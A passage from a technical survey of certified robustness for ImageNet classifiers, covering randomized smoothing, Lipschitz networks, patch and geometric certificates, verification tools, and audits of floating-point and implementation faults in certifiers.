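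The diffusion rows show the largest gains, but their certificates are not valid. The proof requires each classifier to see only its own noisy sub-image. To improve denoising, Xia and colleagues recombine the two noisy sub-images before applying the diffusion model, so a change in one sub-image can affect both classifiers. They assume, without proof, that an attack has little influence on the denoiser. Without that assumption, the valid radius is smaller by a factor of √2, which cancels the method's theoretical advantage.

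Xia and colleagues also report 21% to 29% certified accuracy at radius 2, where their ordinary classifiers score zero. This comparison means little, because they tested ordinary smoothing only up to σ = 0.5, where it cannot certify a radius above 1.9 with 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Earlier methods at σ = 1 had already reached 30.4% certified accuracy at radius 2.

### Whether Lipschitz networks lack capacity

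A Lipschitz certificate does not use noise, so the theorems on smoothing do not apply to it. The usual concern with Lipschitz networks is that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot represent a good enough classifier. Lai and colleagues formalize this concern to motivate the loss function for BRONet.

They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a given class can match random labels of +1 and −1. They also use a margin loss that is 1 for a wrong answer, falls steadily as the margin grows, and reaches zero at a margin of τ. With high probability, for a network trained on n images,

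training margin loss ≥ true error rate − 2 × complexity − a small term that shrinks with n.

They then bound the complexity by L/τ times the average ℓ2 length of the training images, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A small L means low complexity, and they conclude that training cannot give every image a large margin.

The inequality is too weak to show that the error rate must be high. Even if the complexity were zero, it would only show that the training loss cannot be much lower than the true error rate. A classifier with no errors and a training loss of zero would satisfy it.

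The bound on complexity is also too loose to be useful on ImageNet. An image with pixel values around 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194. For L = 1 and τ = 0.2, the margin needed at a radius of 36/255, the bound is about 970. The margin loss never exceeds 1, so its complexity is already at most 1.

A simple construction shows that a Lipschitz constant of 1 is no obstacle in principle. For two classes A and B, define the score

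F(x) = ½ × (distance from x to the nearest B image − distance from x to the nearest A image),

and answer A when it is positive. Moving x by δ changes each distance by at most ‖δ‖₂, so F is 1-Lipschitz. On any A image, F equals half the distance to the nearest B image, and this is also the radius it certifies. No classifier that labels both images correctly could guarantee a larger radius for the two of them.

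Two photographs whose pixel values differ by a root mean square of 0.3 are 116 apart in L2 distance, which leaves room for a radius of 58 around each. A radius of 3 requires them to be only 6 apart, or about 4 grey levels per value. Apart from near-duplicates, two photographs should rarely be that similar.

Brau and colleagues report a 2025 theorem that large enough 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate such functions. But the theorem does not give a method for finding a suitable network or guarantee that it has a practical size. The function F would be useless on new photographs, because it labels each one by its nearest neighbour in pixel distance, which is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

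LiResNet's underfitting and LipNeXt's small gains from extra size suggest that capacity is nonetheless a problem in practice. These observations are better evidence than the complexity bound, but they apply to current architectures and training methods, not to all functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### Limits that apply to every classifier

Ambiguous labels limit accuracy regardless of the architecture or proof technique. Suppose that 70% of photographs of a certain kind are labeled "husky" and the other 30% "malamute", with nothing in the picture to tell them apart. No classifier can then exceed 70% on these photographs in clean accuracy, accuracy under attack or certified accuracy.

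Pairs of nearby images with different labels also limit certified accuracy. If two such images are less than 2r apart, no classifier can be correct and robust at radius r on both, because the image halfway between them would need both labels. At least one image in each pair must therefore count as a failure. If 10% of a test set consisted of non-overlapping pairs like this, certified accuracy could not exceed 95%.

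This second restriction tightens as r grows, but at the radii in use it should have little effect on ImageNet. At radius 36/255 it affects only pairs of images less than 0.28 apart, an average difference of under a fifth of a grey level per value. At radius 3 it still affects only nearly identical pairs.

The first restriction, label ambiguity, cannot be severe either. AdvXL has 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, so label ambiguity must allow at least about that much and cannot explain why LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. AdvXL's accuracy under attack is also well above the best certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2. Unless stronger attacks close that gap, classifiers more robust than the best certified ones already exist, but we lack a way to prove their robustness.

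## Certificates for patches, geometric changes and other threats

Researchers have certified ImageNet classifiers against much larger changes than the small ℓ2 perturbations of the previous sections. They have certified 62% of test images against a square patch that can replace 2% of the picture with anything, 70% against brightness shifts of up to 40%, and 30% against rotations of up to 30 degrees. The attacker has less freedom in each case. For example, a patch leaves the other 98% of the picture unchanged, and a brightness shift varies only one number. Methods that analyse a network layer by layer could in principle handle many kinds of change, but they have made the least progress on networks large enough for ImageNet.

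### How two rounds of masking defeat a patch

A patch attack imitates a sticker on an object. The attacker picks a square anywhere in the picture and sets its pixels to any values. A 32×32 square contains 3,072 colour values, so the change can have an ℓ2 size of up to 55, compared with at most 3 in most smoothing papers. But a patch certificate doesn't cover any change outside the square, even of one grey level.

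*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies predictions against patches by masking parts of the image. It works with any classifier and uses no random sampling. Since the defender does not know where the patch is, the masks are arranged so that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them. For a 32×32 patch, the default set has 36 square masks, each 64 pixels wide, with neighbouring masks mostly offset by 33 pixels.

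1. Apply each mask to the picture in turn and classify the 36 results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority, keep it in place, and apply all 36 masks again on top of it. If the 36 new labels all agree with the label from that mask alone, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this check, return the majority label.

Xiang and colleagues certify a test image by checking that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all.

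Suppose a picture of a dog passes this test and an attacker adds a patch. At least one mask covers the whole patch. Under that mask, the attacked picture is identical to the clean one, so the classifier still labels it "dog". The 36 labels therefore can't all be the same wrong class.

A wrong minority label can't pass the check in step 2 either. If the classifier predicts "cat" under some mask, one of the masks added on top will hide the patch. The input is then identical to the clean picture under two masks, so the classifier predicts "dog", which breaks the agreement.

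If "dog" is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch passes the check, because all 36 new labels come from the clean picture under two masks. The method therefore returns "dog" whatever the patch contains.

| Patch on a 224×224 picture | Share of pixels | Largest ℓ2 size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 1% | 39 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 32×32 | 2% | 55 | 83.9% | 62.1% |
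| Larger square | 3% | 67 | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 64×64 | 8% | 111 | over 80% | 46.1% |
| 112×112 | 25% | 194 | over 80% | 20.5% |

These results are for a vision transformer that had 84.8% clean accuracy without the defence. The best earlier method reached 26.0% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image, with 54.6% clean accuracy. Most earlier methods needed networks whose features each depend on a small part of the image, which limits how many features a patch can corrupt but makes the network less accurate.

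PatchCleanser's default version took 0.67 seconds to label a picture. A faster version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3% against patches covering 2% of the picture, because when there are fewer masks, each must be larger to leave no gaps.

### The patch's size has to be known in advance

The proof allows any patch content but assumes a maximum patch size. If the patch is larger than the defender planned for, it may not fit under any mask, and the guarantee no longer applies. Planning for a larger patch hardly affects clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy. Masks designed for a 64×64 patch give 46.1% certified accuracy against square patches of that size or smaller.

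The shape and number of patches also affect certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% of 500 test images against one square covering 1% of the pixels, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. They certified 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square.

### Later patch results

Certified accuracy under PatchCleanser depends on how well the classifier labels images with two masks applied, so much of the later work has focused on training. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) changes the training to improve accuracy on such images.

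*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) suggests that training classifiers on masked images can greatly increase the share of images PatchCleanser certifies. In a test on German traffic signs with a 2.4% patch, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images with ordinarily trained classifiers, compared with 53.5% and 60.0% after training on masked images.

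*PatchCURE* (2023) aims to reduce the computation required. It can apply the masks to a network's intermediate features instead of the image, so the early layers need to run only once.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracies against patches on ImageNet, with 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, using one round of masking. However, its theorems don't establish these figures, because they prove that enough masks (six in the main experiments) hide each possible patch, but not that the final vote returns the correct label.

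If the labels disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if none does. By the paper's formula, the 2% setting needs at least 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's 666 combinations. Six of the 1,176 masks hide the patch, and the attacker may be able to influence the other 1,170 votes. If 1,169 of those became "cat" and one stayed "dog", "dog" would have seven votes. No label would have exactly six, so CertMask would return "cat".

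CertMask's reported 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, an older method that uses one round of masks only to detect patches. The CertMask figure may therefore include all images that the classifier labels correctly under each mask on its own, which is not enough to guarantee a correct final answer.

Apart from CertMask's, the best figure since PatchCleanser is probably the 64.9% for 2% patches that Lyu and colleagues quote for MSGreedyCutout, less than 3 points above PatchCleanser's 2021 result. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends patch certificates to classifiers that give an image several labels, still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label classifiers.

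### Brightness, blur, rotation and scaling

An attacker who changes a picture's brightness chooses a single number, so smoothing can randomise that number instead of the pixels. *TSS* (2020) certifies several kinds of change this way. For brightness, it classifies many copies of the picture, each lightened or darkened by a random amount. If the attacker shifts the brightness by b, the distribution of random shifts moves by b, and the usual smoothing formula applies with b in place of ‖δ‖₂.

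For example, if the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, certifying every shift up to 0.4 requires about 91% of the copies to get the same label. That is realistic because most objects remain recognisable in a lighter or darker picture. Adding 0.4 to every pixel value is a change of 155 in ℓ2 size, and pixel noise strong enough to certify an ℓ2 radius that large would destroy the picture.

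This argument requires that two changes of the same kind, applied in turn, equal a single change of that kind. Brightness shifts add up, and so do the squared radii of Gaussian blurs. Rotations of a digital picture don't combine exactly, because each rotation estimates new pixel values from neighbouring ones. Turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 30.

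For rotation and scaling, TSS therefore tests many closely spaced settings. It calculates how far an image at any setting in between can be from the nearest tested image in ℓ2 distance, and covers that distance with ordinary pixel smoothing. DeformRS, another smoothing method for geometric changes, also randomises deformation parameters.

| Change on ImageNet | Range | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
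|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness together | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | radius up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, certified accuracy is within one percentage point of the same classifier's accuracy under attack. The gap grows to 7 points for rotation and 10 for scaling, where the method must also account for differences between the settings it tests.

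The certificates do not always come with better measured robustness. Under attack, the ordinary network did about as well as TSS on rotation and 13 points better on scaling. These figures should be fairly reliable, because the attacker chooses only one number and can try nearly the whole range. TSS is therefore probably less robust to scaling than the ordinary network, despite its guarantee.

TSS can also certify combinations of changes. On handwritten digits, a much easier problem than ImageNet, it certified 96.6% of images against rotations of up to 50 degrees combined with brightness shifts of up to 20% and an ℓ2 change of up to 0.05.

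### Changes to a few scattered pixels

In the ℓ0 threat model, an attacker may change a limited number of pixels, at any positions and to any values. Masks don't work well here, because there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose ten pixels from a 224×224 image.

Randomized ablation, a relative of smoothing, gives the classifier many copies of the image, each with only a small random share of the pixels visible. If each copy shows 2% of the pixels, an attack that alters ten pixels leaves about 82% of the copies unchanged. It can therefore change at most about 18% of the votes, so a label that had 69% before the attack keeps its majority. Recognising 1,000 classes from so few pixels is the main difficulty.

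Ordinary ℓ2 certificates give a little protection too, since a radius of 3 covers every change to three pixels.

### Bound propagation and exact verification

Bound propagation starts with a range for each pixel value and calculates the range of values that each unit in the network can take. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the prediction is safe. The method suits ℓ∞ changes, which give every pixel value its own range.

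The simplest version treats units as independent even when they depend on each other. Suppose one layer turns x and y into x + y and x − y, and the next takes half the sum and half the difference of those values, which gives back x and y. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, both intermediate values lie between −2 and 2. Treating them as independent gives final ranges of −2 to 2, twice as wide as the true ones. After eight such pairs of layers, the computed ranges are 256 times too wide.

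Better methods express each unit's bounds as linear functions of the input, so that x and y cancel correctly in this example. They still lose precision at a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative, because no single straight line describes its output. A verifier can recover the precision by splitting the problem into two cases, one for each sign, and proving both. Thirty such units can require about a billion cases. Larger networks have more units, and a larger ε leaves the sign of more units' inputs uncertain, so both make the proof slower or the bounds looser.

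The annual VNN-COMP contest compares tools that combine these techniques. α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds and case splitting on a GPU, won again in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Vibecheck, a verifier built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second.

One benchmark uses VGG16, an ImageNet network from 2014 with 138 million parameters. The benchmark's 18 problems allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 within a total time limit of six hours, and Vibecheck proved 16.

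This is progress, since bounds on ImageNet-sized networks were too loose to be useful in 2021. But 18 selected problems don't give a certified accuracy, and the benchmark's description doesn't state how much each value could change. VGG16 has about 13.5 million ReLU units at this image size, so the allowed changes presumably left almost all of them with a definite sign. Otherwise there would have been far too many cases to check.

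Results on whole test sets still come from datasets with smaller images. The best Tiny ImageNet network that Ladner and colleagues list has 41.9% clean accuracy and 28.4% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 1/255, a quarter of the usual attack radius on full ImageNet. Its training method makes the network easier to verify.

The same networks take longer to verify as they get larger. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 2/255, widening a seven-layer network raised its clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered its certified accuracy from 66.0% to 60.3%. α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14% of images, up from 7%, which could account for the drop. Across six networks and 60,000 images, the unfinished attempts alone took about 35 days of running time.

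Transformers are even further behind. The contest's vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters, while the BEiT classifiers used for smoothing have at least 87 million. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 problems on the contest's transformers at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

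Another benchmark tests whether tools can certify small indoor images against camera movement, over ranges such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The tools proved 93 of its 100 problems. These movement ranges are tiny compared with the 30 degrees that TSS covers, partly because the benchmark replaces the movement with a separate interval for each pixel value. Together, the intervals include a vast number of images that no camera movement could produce, and the verifier has to prove all of them safe.

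### Why each certificate needs a formula

A certificate covers every picture in a set, so the proof needs an exact description of that set and a bound on the worst case within it. PatchCleanser's proof relies on every allowed patch fitting under a mask, and TSS's relies on successive brightness shifts adding together, so neither proof applies to the other kind of change. The guarantees also belong to different classifiers, so they don't automatically combine to cover an attacker who both darkens a picture and puts a sticker on it.

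Many people think of the set of allowed changes as "any change a person would not notice". No formula describes this set exactly, and what people notice depends on the viewer, the screen and the viewing time. ℓ2 distance is a poor substitute because it can be larger for a faint brightening of the whole picture than for a few white dots that are easier to see. A neural network trained to predict what people notice could define the set, but it could have adversarial examples of its own.

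A classifier also can't sensibly be required to give the same label to every two pictures that people can't tell apart. A picture of a dog can fade into a picture of a cat over thousands of steps, each too small to notice, so the classifier would have to call the cat a dog. A workable requirement can apply only around selected pictures, such as clear photographs of one object, and nobody has an exact definition of those either.

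### Are small norm balls a useful threat model?

The case for norm balls is that they set a minimum standard of robustness that anyone can measure. If changes smaller than one grey level per pixel value can alter a classifier's answer, the classifier isn't robust to every change people fail to notice. Many undefended classifiers fail this test. Norm balls also let researchers compare methods on the same scale, which would be much harder with a definition based on human judgement.

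The case against these certificates is that they assume rules real attackers seldom have to follow. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should describe at least one convincing situation in which those rules apply, preferably one based on a real system with a plausible attacker.

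Patches are a fairly realistic threat, since someone can print a sticker and put it on a traffic sign. A small ℓ2 ball is harder to justify, because it assumes an attacker who can edit the digital file precisely but has some reason to keep the ℓ2 norm of the change below 0.5 or 3. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter, for example, has no such reason.

These arguments are compatible if norm balls are used to test for failure. A classifier that fails inside a small ball has a real weakness, and a certificate proves that this weakness is absent. The certificate is evidence of security only if attackers will stay inside the ball, and the argument that they will is weak for most of the situations described here.

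## Audits of what certificates guarantee in practice

Programs that compute certificates have issued false ones, both for Lipschitz networks and for smoothing. At useful radii, the known false certificates involve networks or inputs constructed to expose a fault, and on ordinary networks the repaired programs mostly give results similar to the originals. But even a valid certificate doesn't show that the label is correct. In one ImageNet test, a fifth of the certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 were for wrong labels, and a deployed system can't identify these because it doesn't have the true labels.

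### Faults in a certification program

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that proves code meets its specification. It also reports three faults in the reference code for GloRo, the 2021 method that trains with estimated Lipschitz constants. The code could compute far too small a constant for a layer with small weights. For extremely small weights, rounding could reduce the constant to zero. The code also certified, at every radius, any output whose class scores were all equal, although a tie is the least stable prediction.

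To demonstrate the error with small weights, researchers prepared a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network had no special robustness, but GloRo's code reported 98.42% certified accuracy at ε = 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

This failure occurs only if someone chooses the weights to cause it, as a supplier might when publishing a network with false claims about it. Tobler and colleagues trained three networks normally with GloRo's method, and their verified certifier gave certified accuracies only 0.01 to 0.22 points below those from the original code. GloRo's published results are therefore probably close to correct.

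The verified certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without bias terms, which excludes LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt. Bound propagation is even harder to verify. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) points out that the main bound propagation tools are large programs in general-purpose languages, with features such as pointer arithmetic that make Dafny unsuitable for verifying them.

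### Bounding a layer's constant from above

GloRo and LiResNet estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant by power iteration, which measures how much the weight matrix stretches one vector. Each step turns the vector closer to the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate never exceeds the true constant but can fall below it, which can make the certified radius too large.

Gram iteration, the method in the verified certifier, repeatedly replaces a layer's matrix M with MᵀM. Each step squares all the singular values, so the largest soon becomes much larger than the others. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. After n steps, the 2ⁿ-th root of this norm is an upper bound on the original layer's Lipschitz constant.

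Suppose a layer has singular values 2 and 1.9, and power iteration starts from a vector halfway between the two corresponding right singular vectors. The layer's true Lipschitz constant is 2.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

In a network with twelve such layers, stopping power iteration after six steps would make the certified radius 14% too large. Stopping Gram iteration after three steps would make it 24% too small, which loses some certificates but doesn't create false ones.

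Tobler and colleagues ran Gram iteration in exact fractions, which took 20 minutes for a network trained on small clothing images and hours for a CIFAR-10 network. A later version uses ordinary 64-bit numbers with a bound on the rounding error, and takes 19.5 seconds for the same CIFAR-10 network.

Orthogonal layers need no estimate of their Lipschitz constant, provided they are orthogonal in practice. Lai and colleagues cite earlier work in which SOC layers, which truncate an infinite series, had Lipschitz constants above 1. They also found that LOT can lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic, and that replacing its recommended starting weights with a common random initialization made a layer non-orthogonal. BRO avoids iteration, but the six penalized layers in BRONet's ImageNet version still need estimates.

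Lai and colleagues checked their certificates on small images by running AutoAttack, and accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy at every radius. This test can catch only large errors, because the gaps of 6 to 22 points between the two accuracies leave room for many false certificates. Checking whether any attack succeeds on a certified image would be much more sensitive, since one success within the certified radius proves a fault.

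### Rounding inside the network

Even a perfect certifier can produce a wrong certificate for a network that rounds its calculations. Most networks run in float32, a format with about seven significant digits. Rounding can change a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as it runs has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether floating-point arithmetic invalidates certificates from the verified certifier. On ordinary float32 networks for small images, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. Murray also searched at the usual radii and found none for any test image.

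Murray then chose weights that magnify rounding errors. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, a search found an image within the radius that the network labeled differently. On CIFAR-10, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss adversarial examples.

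Murray's repair bounds how far rounding could move the scores at any point within the radius, and requires the margin to be larger by that amount. At the usual radii, it certifies no images on the altered networks. On the ordinary networks, the share of images certified fell from 95.7% to 95.5% on MNIST, but from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding error against a more precise run of the same network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 33.0%. When Murray adjusted an existing bound-propagation tool to allow for most float32 rounding, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.3% to 3.0%.

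Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 loss to the ratio of the input's length to the radius, which is 207. A network with the same architecture for handwritten characters, where the ratio is 35, lost only 1.2 points. An ImageNet picture has about seven times the ℓ2 length of a CIFAR-10 picture, and Lipschitz papers use the same radius of 36/255 for both. The ImageNet ratio is therefore around 1,400, so the repair could cause a far larger loss there. That loss would come from allowing for the worst possible rounding and would not show that existing ImageNet certificates are false.

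### LipNeXt's low precision

Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits. Computing certificates in the same format would be risky. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can shift a class score in that range by 0.03. A certificate at 36/255 needs a margin of only 0.20 between the top two scores, and rounding them could account for almost a third of that margin.

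In Murray's float16 experiments, the repaired check certified nothing, and ordinary networks had false certificates at radii up to about 0.009. Bfloat16 is eight times less precise, so if these radii grow in proportion to the rounding error, they could reach 0.07, half of 36/255.

Rounded weights would add to the problem. Rounding a large orthogonal matrix to bfloat16 raises its largest singular value by roughly 0.2%. A 32-block LipNeXt multiplies by 96 such matrices, so the bound on its Lipschitz constant would rise by about 23%. Correcting for this would lower certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by three or four points, judging by how quickly LipNeXt's accuracy falls between radius 0 and 36/255.

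Training in bfloat16 does not by itself cause these errors. Computing the final certificate in float32, with weights made orthogonal at that precision, would make them tens of thousands of times smaller. This would add little computation because the certificate takes one run per image.

### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Smoothing's proof relies on the overlap between noisy copies of an image and noisy copies of its attacked version. In exact arithmetic, any noisy copy of one could also have come from the other. But adding noise to a pixel in floating-point arithmetic can produce only some of the representable values, and the pixel's original value determines which ones. Each noisy value therefore contains a little information about the original, and thousands of them together can identify which image the noise was added to.

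Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built classifiers that respond to such traces. In a one-dimensional example, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point even though an adversarial example was only 0.8 away. Another classifier got 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sorted into two classes, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use this flaw to pass a robustness test if it knew the test images in advance.

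Their repair rounds noisy pixel values to whole steps on a 0-to-255 scale that is extended at both ends. It samples these rounded values directly using random integers instead of adding floating-point noise to the image. The smoothing theorem then applies to the classifier with a rounding step in front. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the repaired and standard procedures differed by at most 0.4 points in certified accuracy. Since the theorem allows any base classifier, the same repair should work in front of a diffusion denoiser.

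The repair adds almost no time if every image gets the same set of noise. Certifying an ImageNet image with ResNet-50 and 10,000 noisy copies took 8.65 seconds without the repair, 8.67 seconds with the repair and shared noise, and 129 seconds with the repair and fresh noise for each image. Each certificate is still valid with shared noise, but one unlucky draw can affect many images. The noise would also have to stay secret, because the confidence bound does not cover an attacker who designs an image around known noise.

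### Stable predictions and correct ones

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that users will mistake certificates for proof of security. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and an image that someone has already altered can also receive one.

Suppose a classifier certifies an incoming picture as "cat" with a radius of 0.5. If an attacker changed the picture by less than 0.5, the classifier would also have called the original "cat", so the attack didn't change the prediction. If the attacker changed it by 5, the original may have clearly shown a dog. The certificate is valid in both cases, so the user can't use it to tell them apart.

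Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to look for adversarial examples, so only trusted users should see the certificates. They also worry that a "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protections. They think certificates are more likely to produce "security theater", though they acknowledge the counterargument that partial protection is better than none.

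Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, as Brau and colleagues note, so the objection about correctness does not undermine the published figures. If the pictures a system will receive resemble the test set, its certified accuracy estimates the share it will label correctly despite any attack within the radius. An operator could also make this estimate by labelling a sample of the system's own pictures.

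This average does not tell the operator which certificates to trust. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report both the share of ImageNet pictures certified and the share certified with the correct label. Their figures for ordinary smoothing with ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5 show how many certificates belong to mistakes:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certificates with a wrong label |
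|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 10% |

Unaltered images certified at larger radii are more often labelled correctly. Cullen and colleagues accept that altered images may tend to have smaller radii, but note that no theory guarantees it. An attacker who can make large changes could aim for an image with a large radius.

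### Failures, abstentions and delay

Smoothing usually allows a 0.1% chance that a picture's certified radius is too large, so a service that certified a million pictures a day could issue up to 1,000 such radii daily.

Pictures without certificates are a bigger practical problem. In the table above, 30% of pictures have no certificate at radius 0.14, and 45% have none at 0.5. A system has to send these to a person, try another method or accept the label without proof. An attacker who cannot change a label may still prevent a certificate, which could overload human reviewers.

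Certifying an image with a diffusion denoiser takes about nine minutes on one GPU. Cullen and colleagues point out that the noisy copies of the image can be processed in parallel, so about 300 GPUs could cut the wait to a few seconds, though the total computation would be the same.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose replacing most smoothing certificates with a proxy, a check that needs much less computation. The proxy adds noise to an image once and accepts the prediction if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold.

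The method sets the threshold using 200 to 500 unlabelled images. It first computes ordinary smoothing certificates for them, then adds noise once to each image that failed to get one, and picks the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely accepts these noisy copies. The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future images will both have their label changed by an attack and be accepted by the proxy.

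An attack can also make the proxy more likely to approve, so the method has to calibrate to a stricter limit than 5%. By the smoothing theorem, this limit is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ),

or 2.7% at r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5. It falls to 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The calibration formula adds one error to the count as a precaution, so with 500 pictures it can never show a rate below 1/501, or 0.2%. This explains why the standard version certifies nothing at 0.75. A version that draws many more noisy copies during calibration does reach that radius.

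| Method (ResNet-50, σ = 0.5) | Certified and correct, r = 0.14 | Certified and correct, r = 0.5 | Runs per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 56.1% | 47.6% | 2,000 |
| Proxy | 48.5% | 28.0% | 51 |

The proxy needs only one run, but choosing the label by majority vote takes another 50. If the system also computes a full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve a prediction, it approves 72% of pictures at radius 0.14, slightly more than ordinary smoothing, and needs 829 runs on average. The extra approvals are possible because the proxy may approve predictions that smoothing cannot certify.

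LipNeXt is the natural comparison at this radius, with 41.2% certified accuracy from a single run. Its guarantee holds for each certified picture, while the proxy's holds only on average. The 5% limit applies to all pictures, not just approved ones, so with 56% of pictures approved, up to 9% of the approvals could be false, although the measured rates were lower.

Smoothing's 0.1% failure rate comes from random sampling of the noise and applies to every picture, whereas the proxy's errors may be concentrated in particular pictures or classes. The proxy's guarantee assumes that the attacker does not choose the pictures. Someone trying to get a prohibited picture past a filter can choose one on which the proxy tends to fail. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where some errors are tolerable, such as checking large datasets or deciding when to compute a full certificate.

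### Use outside research

There is little public evidence that deployed systems use certificates. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certification research projects had remained at low technology readiness levels. They recommend a shared, audited code base modelled on OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project in which contributors check both the code and its proofs. They also want researchers to compare how much time and memory different methods need, because organisations have little information for choosing between them.

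The 2020 experiments with denoised smoothing on commercial image-labelling services came close to such use. But the researchers were outsiders who sent noisy pictures to the services, so the experiments show that certification is possible for such products, not that the companies offer it.
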